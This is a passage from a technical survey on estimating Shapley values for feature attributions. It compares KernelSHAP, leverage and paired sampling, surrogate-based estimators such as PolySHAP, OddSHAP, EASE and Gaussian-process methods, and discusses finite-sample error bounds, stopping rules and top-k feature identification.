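The ranking of the distributions differs from the worst-case ranking, since leverage sampling is slightly more accurate than intermediate sampling and clearly more accurate than kernel sampling. The weights in the table may explain why. For a product of two features, R_s is proportional to s(n − s), so the misfit is largest at the sizes where leverage sampling draws the most coalitions per query. With paired sampling, the part of the misfit that still causes error follows the same pattern for a product of three features. This predicts that with 101 features, kernel sampling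 has 1.76 times the squared error of leverage sampling, and the measured ratio on Communities is 1.67. On Correlated, the predicted ratio is 1.61 and the measured ratio is 1.72. On NHANES, the predicted ratio of 1.69 is too high, as the measured ratio is 1.21.

Two other results are harder to explain. On Communities, the SHAP library's squared error was 80 times that of regression with kernel sampling, although both fit the same kind of regression to paired samples. In Musco and Witter's experiments, the library's error on the same dataset was only about 1.5 times that of Leverage SHAP. Regression without replacement also did much worse than regression with replacement on several datasets. With leverage sampling, its squared error was 27 times as large on Correlated and 44 times as large on NHANES. Avoiding repeated coalitions should, if anything, reduce the noise, so the cause is more likely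 to be differences between the programs than the sampling schemes. Each dataset contributes only one explained prediction, so the size of these gaps may not be typical.

Subtracting the straight line usually reduced the product form's error. With leverage sampling without replacement, the relative squared error fell from 0.0195 to 0.0078 on the Correlated dataset and from 0.432 to 0.179 on Diabetes. On California and NHANES, however, subtracting the line slightly increased the error.

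### Experiments on images

Chen and colleagues trained random forests on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and averaged the errors over ten test images. The paper lists MNIST with 784 features, but its appendix treats 64 features as the complete set, so the experiment seems to have used images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. With 1,000 queries, the relative squared error was 0.008 for regression, 0.013 for the SHAP library and 0.066 for the product form.

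CIFAR-10 is a much harder test because each image has 3,072 features. Some binomial coefficients then have more than 900 digits, so the program avoids computing them and uses Poisson approximations to decide how many coalitions of each size to draw. The mean relative squared errors were:

| Queries | Product form | Regression | SHAP library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29.4 | 1.47 | 51,800 |
| 10,000 | 2.93 | 6.60 | 14.7 |
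| 100,000 | 0.295 | 0.251 | 0.572 |

Returning 0 for every feature would give a relative squared error of 1, so none of the three estimators was useful with 10,000 queries or fewer. Even with 100,000 queries, the rank correlation with the exact values was only 0.69 for regression, 0.66 for the product form and 0.58 for the library.

Chen and colleagues conclude that regression is accurate even with few samples and improves on all the other estimators, but the product form did better with 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10. Their theorem accounts for this, because the regression bound contains the term η log(n/δ), which the bound for the product form lacks. With leverage sampling, δ = 0.05 and 3,072 features, the matrix Chernoff inequality requires about 221,000 queries to rule out a poorly determined fit, more than twice the largest budget in the experiment.

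### A leading error term shared by many estimators

Comparing distributions by ρ makes sense only if ρ determines the actual error, not just an upper bound on it. For the product form, the mean squared error is exactly (ρ(b) − ‖φ − α**1**‖²)/m. For regression, Chen and colleagues prove that the ratio of the mean squared errors under two distributions approaches the ratio of their ρ(r). The proof assumes that very large errors are not too common, which they expect to hold in practice but consider hard to verify. Their correction term is of order (1 + η)·√(η/m), so it is small only when m is far above η³. With leverage sampling, that means far more than 7,000 queries for twenty features and far more than a million for a hundred.

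Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, reduce this requirement to roughly n queries, multiplied by a power of log n. They consider estimators that draw coalitions independently from a known distribution and receive exact values of v. For many of these, the error in player i's estimate has the form

φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ = (1/m)·Σ_t ψ(S_t) + remainder,

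where S₁, …, S_m are the sampled coalitions and

ψ(S) = ( cᵢ(S)/p_S ) · ( v(S) − h(S) ) + φᵢ(h) − φᵢ(v).

Here cᵢ(S) is the weight of v(S) in the formula for φᵢ. The function h, called the working surrogate, approximates v, and φᵢ(h) is player i's Shapley value when h replaces v. Because ψ(S) has mean zero, the leading term of the mean squared error is the variance of ψ(S) divided by m. To leading order, estimators of this kind differ only in their sampling distribution and their surrogate.

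Some methods choose h explicitly, while in others it is implicit. For unbiased KernelSHAP, h is zero and there is no remainder. For KernelSHAP, h is the additive function given by the true Shapley values, so v − h is the misfit with its sign reversed. Methods that average the queried values within each group of coalitions use the group averages as h. Stratified SVARM, for example, groups coalitions by size and by whether they include player i.

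In the three-feature example, with both coalition sizes equally likely, the formula gives these leading errors for the whole vector:

| Estimator | Surrogate h | Mean squared ℓ2 error |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | zero | 3.83/m |
| The same with λ = α | straight line in the coalition size | 1.17/m |
| KernelSHAP | additive function given by the Shapley values | 1/m |
| Averages grouped as in Stratified SVARM | average of v within each group | 0.17/m |

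A different model can reverse the last two rows. If v depends on feature 1 alone, KernelSHAP's surrogate is exact and its leading error is zero. The group averages for features 2 and 3 combine coalitions with and without feature 1, so those estimates remain noisy. Liu and colleagues use the formula to design EASE, an estimator that chooses the surrogate and the sampling distribution together.

Liu and colleagues bound the remainder after the leading term for representative weighted averages and regression methods. They show that the leading term gives the mean squared error with a small relative error once m is at least of order n times a power of log n. The formula can therefore be useful in practice with far fewer than 2^n queries. The second term in Chen and colleagues' bound for KernelSHAP, η log(n/δ), is also of order n times a power of log n, because η grows like n log n.

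Neither growth rate gives a specific number of queries for a particular n, but both help explain the CIFAR-10 results. With 3,072 features, n ln n is already about 25,000, so we cannot expect the leading terms to predict which estimator is more accurate with 10,000 queries.

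## Do paired sampling and surrogate models improve the guarantees?

To leading order, an estimator's error depends on how it samples coalitions and on the part of v that its surrogate misses. A better surrogate makes that part smaller, and paired sampling, which also queries the complement of every sampled coalition, cancels some of it. Both can reduce errors many times over for models with enough structure. But neither improves the guarantee that holds for every v with values between 0 and 1, and pairing can double the number of queries needed to achieve it.

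### Odd and even parts

Any value function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when we replace a coalition with its complement, and an even part, which stays the same:

v_odd(S) = ( v(S) − v(N∖S) ) / 2, v_even(S) = ( v(S) + v(N∖S) ) / 2.

Shapley values depend only on the odd part. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) bases both a theory of pairing and a new estimator on this fact. To see why it holds, take an order in which player i joins the coalition P, and then reverse the order. Player i now joins N∖(P ∪ {i}), forming N∖P. The even part has the same value on a coalition and its complement, so i's contribution to the even part changes sign but not size. Every order has a reverse, so these contributions average to zero over all orders.

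In the three-feature example, f = x₁ + x₂·x₃, the eight coalitions form four complementary pairs:

| Pair | v | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ and {1, 2, 3} | 0 and 2 | −1 and 1 | 1 |
| {1} and {2, 3} | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| {2} and {1, 3} | 0 and 1 | −1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {3} and {1, 2} | 0 and 1 | −1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 |

The odd part equals −1 + x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/2 on all eight coalitions, so it is additive, and its coefficients are the Shapley values. For any product of two features xᵢ·xⱼ, the odd part is (xᵢ + xⱼ − 1)/2, which is also additive with the Shapley values as coefficients. The even part contains everything about a two-way interaction that an additive function cannot match.

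### What pairing does to a regression

The misfit of a coalition S is a + b, where a comes from the odd part and b from the even part. The misfit of its complement is −a + b, so the two squares add up to 2a² + 2b². KernelSHAP fits an additive function with the correct values on ∅ and N. The even part of any such function is the constant (v(∅) + v(N))/2, so b does not depend on the credits. With paired samples, KernelSHAP therefore fits only the odd part of v.

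In the example, the pairs {1}, {2, 3} and {2}, {1, 3} are enough to give the exact Shapley values. The first pair gives −1 + x₁ = 0 and the second gives −1 + x₂ = −1/2, so the estimate is (1, 1/2, 1/2). The coalitions {1} and {2} without their complements would give (1, 0, 1).

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired KernelSHAP is exact for every v without interactions among three or more players, provided that the sampled coalitions determine a unique fit. Any n − 1 coalitions that meet this condition are enough, together with their complements, and they need not be random. Including v(∅) and v(N), this takes 2n queries, or 40 for twenty features, the same number as evaluating one order and its reverse.

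For a general v, *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that paired KernelSHAP returns the same estimates as a paired regression that also includes a coefficient for every product of two features, provided the larger regression has a unique solution. With twenty features, the larger regression has 210 coefficients, but paired KernelSHAP returns the same estimates by fitting only twenty. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* extends the result to higher orders. Under pairing, adding all four-way products to a regression that already contains the three-way products does not change the estimates, and the same holds for every step from an odd order to the next even one.

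Interactions among three or more features still cause errors. Pairing removes the even misfits but halves the number of independent draws, because m queries give only m/2 pairs. The large-sample error formula for KernelSHAP implies that pairing helps exactly when the even misfits contribute more to the mean squared error than the odd ones. For a product of three features, whenever some but not all of the three are present, the even misfit is 1/2 and the odd misfit 1/6 in magnitude, so their squares are in the ratio 9 to 1. With the same number of queries, the mean squared error is proportional to 9 + 1 for independent draws and 2 · 1 for pairs, so pairing cuts it to a fifth.

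For the model that outputs 1 when an odd number of features is present and 0 otherwise, the effect of pairing depends on whether the total number of features is even or odd. With twenty features, a coalition and its complement always have the same value, so v is even and pairing gives the exact answer. With twenty-one, their values always add up to 1, so v is odd apart from a constant, and pairing doubles the mean squared error.

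Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that pairing never increases the large-sample variance of KernelSHAP, but they compare m single coalitions with m pairs, which take twice as many queries.

Permutation sampling has an advantage over paired KernelSHAP when the players fall into groups that do not interact with each other. The contributions along any single order then add up to the correct total for each group, and averaging them with those from the reversed order gives exact Shapley values in every group without interactions of three or more players. In an example with five players, one order and its reverse gave the first two players' values exactly, while paired KernelSHAP with 100 sampled pairs returned −0.859 for the first player instead of −0.815. The other three players had a three-way interaction, and the same two orders gave 1.48 for one of them instead of 0.60.

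### When pairing raises the error of a weighted average

For the single-query recipe and its relatives, such as unbiased KernelSHAP, Li and colleagues give an exact condition. If sizes s and n − s are equally likely, pairing lowers the mean squared error at a given number of queries if and only if

nD · E[ v(S) · v(N∖S) ] + ‖φ − α**1**‖₂² > 0.

Here α = (v(N) − v(∅))/n is the equal share, and D is the constant from the recipe's query bound. With the best size probabilities, E is the average over the coalitions that the recipe draws. If v never changes sign, as with a predicted probability, neither term can be negative, so pairing cannot raise the error. It lowers the error unless all Shapley values are equal and every pair that the recipe can sample includes a coalition with v(S) = 0. If v takes both signs, pairing can raise the error.

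Subtracting a constant from a positive v can therefore turn pairing from a help into a hindrance. In the three-feature example with both coalition sizes equally likely, the formulas of Li and colleagues give these mean squared ℓ2 errors after m queries:

| Subtracted from v(S) | Independent draws | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.83/m | 1.67/m |
| The constant 2/3 | 1.17/m | 1.67/m |
| The straight line 2s/3 | 1.17/m | 0.33/m |

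Pairing cancels any constant, so the first two entries in the last column agree. Subtracting a suitable constant could therefore give the plain recipe much of the benefit of pairing without halving the number of independent draws. Pairing and the straight line complement each other here, but regression with pairs does better still because it is exact once the fit is unique.

A worst-case guarantee has to cover odd functions, for which pairing wastes queries. If we treat each pair as one sample, the vector inequality requires about 182,000 pairs, or 364,000 queries, to keep the ℓ2 error below 0.05 for twenty features. That is twice as many queries as with independent draws. Musco and Witter's theorem on Leverage SHAP also covers pairing. If we repeat its proof with each pair as one draw, only the odd misfits remain in the main term, so the guarantee improves for models whose odd misfits are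 small enough.

### Sampling only what a surrogate misses

Additivity of Shapley values offers another way to use structure. For any function h,

φ(v) = φ(h) + φ(v − h).

If we can compute the Shapley values of a surrogate h exactly, we need sampling only to estimate those of the remainder v − h. Statisticians call such an h a control variate. The estimate is unbiased even if h approximates v poorly, as long as h does not depend on the coalitions drawn for the remainder.

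For a fixed h, the guarantee for the single-query recipe still holds with v − h in place of v. Suppose h has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 over the coalitions the recipe draws for the twenty-feature model, and its error never exceeds 1. The vector inequality then gives about 7,300 queries for an ℓ2 error below 0.05 with δ = 0.05, instead of 182,000. For δ = 0.001 it gives 15,000, compared with about 590,000 for regression with an additive misfit of 0.1 at every size. But these smaller counts depend on a known bound on the error of h, and they exclude the queries used to find h.

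The simplest surrogate is a constant, whose Shapley values are all zero. Adalina, the method of Li and colleagues, subtracts the average of the queried values, which it computes as it goes along. They prove that its mean squared error exceeds that of the best constant by at most a term that shrinks like 1/m². The proved query count nevertheless gets worse. Every contribution now depends on the whole sample through the average, and the proof pays for this with larger constants:

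T = (36nD\*C²/ε²) · ln(4/δ).

For the running example, that is about 1.9 million queries, which is more than full enumeration needs and over ten times as many as subtracting a fixed 1/2 needs. Adalina is more accurate than subtracting 1/2 whenever the average of v is far enough from 1/2, but its worst-case bound cannot reflect this advantage.

### Polynomials

KernelSHAP already contains an additive surrogate. PolySHAP enlarges it with products of features. For each chosen set T of two or more players, the regression gets a coefficient x_T that counts only when all members of T are present. The program then divides each such coefficient equally among its members:

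φ̂ᵢ = xᵢ + Σ_{T∋i} x_T / |T|.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that a regression over all coalitions returns the exact Shapley values whichever products we include. This holds because least squares projects v onto the chosen class of functions, and projecting onto the larger class of polynomials and then onto the additive functions gives the same result as projecting directly onto the additive functions.

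They also extend Musco and Witter's guarantee for leverage score sampling, replacing n with the number of coefficients, d, and the additive fit's smallest loss with that of the polynomials. With twenty features and all products of up to three features, d is 1,350 instead of 20, so the bound on the ℓ2 error improves only if the smallest loss falls by a factor of more than about 67. The first-order expansion is less pessimistic because its leading term does not contain d. No closed formula is known for the leverage scores of the larger regressions, so in their experiments they sampled all coalition sizes equally often, which is leverage score sampling only for the additive fit.

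The experiments covered 15 games with 8 to 101 players. With paired sampling, adding two-way products made no difference, as the theorem predicts, while adding three-way products often helped. But with 101 players there are 166,650 three-way products, too many to determine with any query budget used in the experiments.

OddSHAP, the estimator in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, keeps only a few higher-order terms. It replaces products with the functions (−1)^|S∩T|, which are odd if T has an odd number of members and even otherwise. The program:

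1. queries m coalitions in complementary pairs,
2. fits boosted decision trees to the answers,
3. picks the odd terms with the largest coefficients in the trees, so that the regression has about m/10 coefficients in total,
4. refits these coefficients by weighted least squares and computes the Shapley values of the result.

With fewer than ten queries per player, it returns the Shapley values of the trees instead. Fumagalli and colleagues again prove only that the regression is consistent, meaning that for any choice of terms it gives exact values once it includes all 2^n coalitions. The terms are chosen using the same query results that the regression is fitted to, and a finite-sample proof would have to account for this.

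### Trees

Trees can represent interactions among many features, and fast algorithms compute their Shapley values exactly. But the Shapley values of a tree model fitted to v may not approach those of v, no matter how many queries one makes. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter et al., 2025) therefore uses the tree model as a control variate and estimates the Shapley values of the difference between v and the model by sampling. Its method, RegressionMSR, splits the sample into parts and corrects each surrogate with query results that were not used to fit it, a technique called cross-fitting.

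In the OddSHAP experiments, all estimators used pairs and about 100 queries per player. These are average mean squared errors, in millionths, for six of the eight games:

| Game (players) | Leverage SHAP | Trees alone | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, language model (14) | 77 | 360 | 31 | 46 |
| Estate (15) | 340 | 33 | 13 | 0.51 |
| Images, vision transformer (16) | 35 | 46 | 10 | 13 |
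| Cancer (30) | 32 | 420 | 300 | 4.2 |
| CG60, synthetic data (60) | 25 | 290 | 76 | 6.2 |
| NHANES (79) | 620 | 700 | 240 | 58 |

Correcting the trees reduced the error in every game, by a factor of almost twelve for the language model. But RegressionMSR was less accurate than the plain additive regression on Cancer and CG60. PolySHAP with three-way products reached 0.32 on Estate but did slightly worse than Leverage SHAP on Cancer and on the two neural networks. The models in the other four games are boosted trees, which may favour estimators that use trees as surrogates or to select terms.

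With 10,000 queries and about a thousand coefficients, OddSHAP's error was 6 to 62 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's, except on Estate, where the gain was larger. Using many more coefficients caused overfitting and increased the error again.

A stronger assumption can reduce the error further when it is true. Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a fixed design by Zhou and colleagues that treats all interactions among five or more players as zero. Its error on Cancer was 0.64 millionths, well below OddSHAP's 4.2, but it was 530 millionths on the vision transformer, where such interactions matter.

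### Fitting the surrogate and the sampling together

RegressionMSR fixes its sampling distribution in advance and fits the trees to predict v as closely as possible. Neither choice necessarily minimises the error of the Shapley values. EASE, by Liu and colleagues, aims at that error directly. It spends a fifth of the budget on a pilot sample and uses it to estimate how large the remainder v − h is at each coalition size. If R_s is the average squared remainder at size s, and all players share one surrogate, the best probability of size s is proportional to

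√( R_s / ( s(n − s) ) ).

When R_s is the same at every size, this is the optimal distribution for the single-query recipe. When v is additive except for one product of two features, R_s is proportional to s(n − s), and the formula makes all sizes equally likely, as in leverage score sampling. EASE then draws new coalitions from the estimated distribution, fits h to minimise the variance the remainder will cause, and corrects it by cross-fitting.

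Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed surrogate and distribution, such an estimate is unbiased and its mean squared error exactly equals the leading term of the first-order expansion. This is not an (ε, δ) guarantee for the whole procedure, because the error also depends on the quality of the pilot sample and the fit.

The experiments with EASE covered six real problems, with up to 200 queries per player. In two of them, the players were the fifty US states, each supplying 500 training examples for a model that predicts incomes in Pennsylvania. EASE had the lowest error over most of the range of budgets. Its lead was clear in the two state problems and in an image problem with sixteen patches, but small on three tabular models with 30 to 101 features, where RegressionMSR came close. In synthetic games with forty players, the gap between the two methods narrowed as single features and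 two-way interactions accounted for more of v, since a simple surrogate then leaves little for a better sampling distribution to improve. This may explain why the lead varied across the real problems. The reference values for the state problems were themselves estimates, from 200,000 queries.

### Choosing each coalition in the light of earlier answers

EASE adapts once, after the pilot sample, and treats all coalitions of the same size alike. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses almost every coalition individually. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values of any set of coalitions are jointly normal. The correlation between the values of two coalitions is a product of factors, one for each player who belongs to only one of them. A factor close to 1 means that the player has little effect on the value.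 *ShaplEIG* estimates these factors from the queried values.

Shapley values are weighted sums of the values v(S), so they too have a normal distribution given the answers so far, with a mean and covariance that the program can compute in polynomial time. ShaplEIG next queries the coalition with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the Shapley values. If the factors were fixed, this choice would depend only on which coalitions it had already queried, but the program re-estimates the factors as it runs, so the answers also affect the choice. If two features seem to interact strongly and the rest barely matter, it can concentrate on coalitions that differ in those two.

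Rundel and colleagues tested ShaplEIG on 15 games with 8 to 101 players, using at most 512 queries. In many of these games, each query requires retraining a model. ShaplEIG was at least as accurate as every competitor except over short ranges of the query budget. A Gaussian process with coalitions drawn by leverage scores was sometimes nearly as accurate. Querying the coalition whose own value was most uncertain often did worse than choosing coalitions at random.

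The computation is slow. Scoring a coalition after t queries takes on the order of n⁴ + t³ steps, and a single run to 2,048 queries took up to 23 hours. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) reduce this time in *ShapleyOG* by modelling only the odd part of v. They prove that, for fixed factors and paired queries, this gives exactly the same distribution of the Shapley values as the full model, with half as many observations to process. ShapleyOG also re-estimates the factors only when the number of queries reaches a power of two. Together with faster integration, these changes made it 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, with about the same accuracy on average. On a game with 101 players, the time for 2,048 queries fell from 18 hours to less than a minute.

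Across 14 games with 14 to 111 players, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 queries and needed up to about half as many queries as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Other estimators did better on a few games with at most 20 players. ShapleyOG was also the most accurate method for a given total time when each query took a tenth of a second or more. At ten milliseconds, the query time in the running example, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner.

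Both Gaussian process methods also return a standard deviation for each Shapley value, but an interval based on it is not an (ε, δ) guarantee. The interval's probability is over functions, and it is correct on average if v is a random draw from the fitted Gaussian process. An (ε, δ) guarantee must hold for every v in the class, with the probability taken over the estimator's choice of coalitions. ShaplEIG is proved consistent, but this means only that its estimate is exact once it has queried all 2^n coalitions.

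A worst-case guarantee depends on choosing coalitions at random. Suppose a method queries a twenty-feature model on 512 coalitions picked by a fixed rule, and the model returns 0 on all of them. The model may return 0 everywhere, in which case the Shapley value of feature 1 is 0. Or it may return 1 on every unqueried coalition that contains feature 1 and 0 elsewhere, in which case that value is at least 0.69. The method gives the same estimate in both cases, so its error is at least 0.34 in one of them. It would need about 340,000 queries to keep the error below 0.05 in both. The single-query recipe achieves this accuracy for all twenty features with about 8,800 random queries and a 5 percent chance of failure.

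ShaplEIG draws its first few coalitions at random, and often its list of candidates too. But it then picks from the list by expected gain, so the probability of querying a given coalition is unknown. The proofs for weighted averages therefore don't apply, because the weighting requires dividing by that probability. A user who also wants a guarantee can stop the adaptive search, treat the mean of the Gaussian process as a fixed surrogate, and use the remaining queries to correct it with independently drawn coalitions.

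## Can a user bound the error of one particular explanation?

The guarantees so far describe an estimator's behaviour over many runs. A user with a single set of estimates needs an error limit for that set, and can get one from a theorem only by knowing every quantity in it. These quantities are all known for permutation sampling on a predicted probability. After 5,348 random orders, a user with twenty features can say with 95 percent confidence that every estimate is within 0.05 of the true value.

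That confidence applies to an explanation chosen before the run. If a user computes a thousand explanations and keeps the fifty most surprising, those fifty may include most of those whose error exceeds the bound.

### Bounds that a user can fill in beforehand

Besides n, ε and δ, the main guarantees require the following:

| Guarantee | What the user must also know | Available before any query? |
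|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling, Hoeffding | range of the marginal contributions | yes, if v has known limits |
| Permutation sampling, Chebyshev | variance of the contributions | only a worst-case value |
| Single-query recipe, Adalina | largest magnitude of v | yes, if v has known limits |
| Stratified SVARM | variance of v within each group of coalitions | only a worst-case value |
| Leverage SHAP, error of the values | γ, the length of φ, a constant | no |
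| KernelSHAP | size of the misfits, a constant | no |

Li and colleagues give a query count for Adalina with every constant written out. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove a bound for Stratified SVARM that contains, for each coalition size, separate variances for coalitions that include the player and coalitions that don't.

The theorems behind the regression bounds hide constants in the O(·) notation, but a reader can recover these from the proofs. A more serious problem is that γ, the misfits and ‖b‖ depend on the values of all coalitions, including those that nobody has queried. Chen and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work and write that such bounds "cannot be instantiated by the user". Using the largest possible ‖b‖ for a bounded v does not help with twenty features because, as shown earlier, the bound then requires more queries than full enumeration.

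Even the guarantee in the first row of the table does not apply to a model that predicts a house price or an unbounded score, because it requires a known limit, and the largest value in a sample does not establish one.

### Bounds computed from the sample

Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, an empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance V of the contributions, and it still holds at finite sample sizes. In a standard version by Maurer and Pontil, m independent contributions with range r satisfy

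|φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ| ≤ √( 2V ln(4/δ) / m ) + 7r ln(4/δ) / ( 3(m − 1) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The second term covers the possibility that the sample has missed rare, large contributions.

Suppose each of the twenty features has contributions with a sample standard deviation of 0.1. With r = 2 and δ = 0.05 divided equally among the features, 923 orders bring every error limit below 0.05. That takes about 17,500 queries, compared with the 101,614 that Hoeffding's inequality requires. The second term, which doesn't depend on the standard deviation, makes up three quarters of the limit, so a smoother model could lower the limit by at most a quarter.

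The formula also works where the normal approximation failed. For the model that outputs 1 only if all twenty features are present, twenty orders could give a textbook interval of just the single point 0. The empirical Bernstein interval from the same orders is 0 ± 1.08, which contains the true value but is too wide to be useful.

Burgess and Chapman (2021), in *Approximating the Shapley Value Using Stratified Empirical Bernstein Sampling*, derive a bound of this type for samples stratified by coalition size. Their algorithm takes at least two samples from each stratum, then draws each further sample from the stratum where it would shrink the bound most. On four 15-player games with a budget of ten contributions per stratum, its average error was 6 to 15 percent below that of the best competing method. With a thousand per stratum, its error was 5 to 17 times smaller, but the algorithm samples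 without replacement and that budget allowed it to draw 225,000 of the 245,760 contributions that exist.

They name the need for a known range as the main limitation. A second limitation is that their proof treats the sample size in each stratum as fixed, while the algorithm chooses it from the observed variances. The bound is still a good guide to where to sample, but its value at the end of an adaptive run is not guaranteed to be a valid error limit.

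KernelSHAP is not an average of independent terms, so the inequality doesn't apply to its estimates directly. It does offer a way around part of the problem that Chen and colleagues describe, because the average squared misfit is an average, and a sample can bound it from above if v has known limits. The steps are:

1. Fit an additive function with the correct total to a first sample.
2. Draw fresh coalitions from KernelSHAP's distribution and compute the squared misfits of that function.
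3. Use the inequality to find an upper limit for their average. The Shapley values have the smallest loss, so the limit holds for them too.
4. Insert the limit into the regression bound and run a new regression with the number of queries it requires.

If there are twenty features, no misfit exceeds 1, and the squared misfits of 2,000 fresh coalitions average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.014, then the true average squared misfit is below 0.0182 with 99 percent confidence. With leverage score sampling and independent draws, about 32,000 further queries then keep the ℓ2 error below 0.05, with a total failure chance of 5 percent, compared with 182,000 queries for the single-query recipe. This procedure is derived from the earlier bounds and is not a published theorem. It does not cover the paired sampling in the SHAP library.

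### Intervals from the normal limit, and when to stop

In practice, software relies on the central limit theorem. Covert and Lee propose stopping when the largest standard error falls below a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest estimates, for example t = 0.01. If the estimates span 0.3, sampling continues until every standard error is below 0.003. Because standard errors shrink like 1/√m, it is also possible to forecast how many samples this will take. If the largest standard error is 0.012 after 1,000 samples, reducing it to 0.003 takes about 16,000 samples in total. In their tests, the forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate with more samples. *SIM-Shapley* (2025), an iterative variant of KernelSHAP, uses the same kind of stopping rule.

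The rule measures precision relative to the spread of the values. If all Shapley values are equal, the gap between their estimates is only noise and shrinks with the standard errors, so sampling never stops. If one feature dominates, the rule can stop while the order of the features with small values is still unclear.

Stopping as soon as an interval looks narrow creates a further problem, because a sample that happens to lack large contributions has a small standard error. For example, a user of the model that needs all twenty features might want one feature's value to within 0.05. If the user first checks the interval after twenty orders, 36 percent of runs stop there with an interval containing only 0, which misses the true value of 0.05. Fixing the sample at 73 orders, as the normal approximation suggests, would reduce the misses to about 12 percent, which is still above the nominal 5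 percent.

An empirical Bernstein bound allows repeated checks if the user divides δ among them. For example, the k-th check can get a share δ/(k(k + 1)), since these shares add up to at most δ. With checks at 100, 200, 400 orders and so on, sampling in the earlier example with a standard deviation of 0.1 stops at 1,600 orders, or about 30,400 queries, which is less than double the number needed with a single check.

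### Finding only the most important features

Many users need only a short list of the most important features. A lender in the United States, for instance, has to tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) defines an (ε, δ) guarantee for this task. With probability at least 1 − δ, every feature on a list of k must have a Shapley value no more than ε below the k-th largest. The features can be listed in any order.

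The stopping rule ends sampling when the highest upper limit among the other features exceeds the lowest lower limit among the k leading features by at most ε. Features that are clearly in or out of the top k can therefore keep wide intervals. When the estimator samples each feature separately, the method makes new queries only for the two features that set these limits. KernelSHAP estimates all features together, so it can use the stopping rule but not this targeted sampling.

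With k = 4, ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the average numbers of model runs were:

| Dataset (features) | Sampled contributions, all intervals narrow | Same, SHAP@k | KernelSHAP, all intervals narrow | Same, SHAP@k | Full enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit (11) | 10,501 | 3,184 | 6,883 | 5,593 | 2,048 |
| UCI Credit (15) | 53,460 | 14,485 | 34,336 | 7,275 | 32,768 |
| HELOC (23) | 95,641 | 9,221 | 59,230 | 12,986 | 8.4 million |
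| German Credit (61) | 397,607 | 27,982 | 221,114 | 27,632 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The savings range from a factor of 1.2 to 14.2, with an average of about five. The last column is not from the paper. The experiments used a single baseline, so each coalition takes one run. For the smallest dataset, computing exact values would have taken fewer runs than any of the four methods.

The guarantee is weaker than its notation implies. Kariyappa and colleagues adapt a proof that used Hoeffding's inequality, but they use intervals based on the central limit theorem, which is least reliable for failure probabilities as small as one in a million. They also check the rule repeatedly without correcting for the repeated checks. The comparison only requires that all intervals contain the true values, so empirical Bernstein intervals, with δ divided among them, would make it valid at finite sample sizes but would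 require more queries.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, object that the tolerance ε lets wrong features onto the list. They instead test whether the observed ranking is correct, and they warn against sampling until such a test succeeds. If two features have equal Shapley values and a user tests for a difference at the 5 percent level after each of ten equal batches of samples, the chance of a false finding is about 19 percent.

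They offer two remedies. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test that remains valid no matter when sampling stops, and StableSHAP discards the data for two features whenever it fails to separate them. Both assume independent, normally distributed estimates with known variances, so the guarantees are again approximate. In tests with 30 inputs per dataset and 50 runs per input, error rates stayed at or below the chosen level in every setting where the methods finished. But SPRT-SHAP failed to verify the order of the top five features in nine of ten settings.

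Without a tolerance, separating close values takes many samples. Under Goldwasser and Hooker's sample-size formula, two features whose contributions have a variance of 0.01 need about 770 samples each if their Shapley values differ by 0.01, and about 77,000 each if they differ by 0.001. When Goldwasser and Hooker tested finished explanations of German Credit predictions at the 5 percent level, they could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

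Rankings based on normal approximations can also fail. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023), which ranks features by their importance across a dataset, reports that its intervals lose their stated coverage when the underlying values have extremely long tails. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) found that a method's performance at estimating all the values does not carry over directly to identifying the top k.

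### Error from the background data

All these bounds compare an estimate with the Shapley values of the value function v that the program queried. If v averages the model's output over a sample of background rows, it differs from the value function that averages over the whole training set, which the user may have wanted. The total error is then at most the sum of the error from sampling coalitions and the error from sampling rows, and sampling more coalitions reduces only the first.

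By additivity, the Shapley values for a set of rows are the average of the Baseline Shapley values for the individual rows. The second error is therefore an ordinary sampling error, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) notes that its mean square typically falls in inverse proportion to the number of rows. Hoeffding's inequality also bounds this error. For twenty features, a predicted probability and δ = 0.05, the bound on the maximum error with a hundred random rows is still 0.37, even if the program queries every coalition.

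Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this effect with five random backgrounds of 100 rows. Their version of one dataset, Give Me Some Credit, has ten features, so the budget of 1,024 coalitions covers every possible coalition, and differences between runs should come mainly from the background. For a transformer model, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 43 percent of comparisons, even though the ℓ2 distances between the same explanations looked negligible. Many features had similar SHAP values, so small changes could reorder them.

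Summarising the data by cluster centres (K-Means) made the runs agree much better. But on this dataset the K-Means explanations had mean ℓ2 distances of 0.026 to 0.051 from the full-background explanation, three to eight times the distances for explanations from random rows. A compressed background defines a different v, so its Shapley values can be stable but differ from the ones the user wanted.

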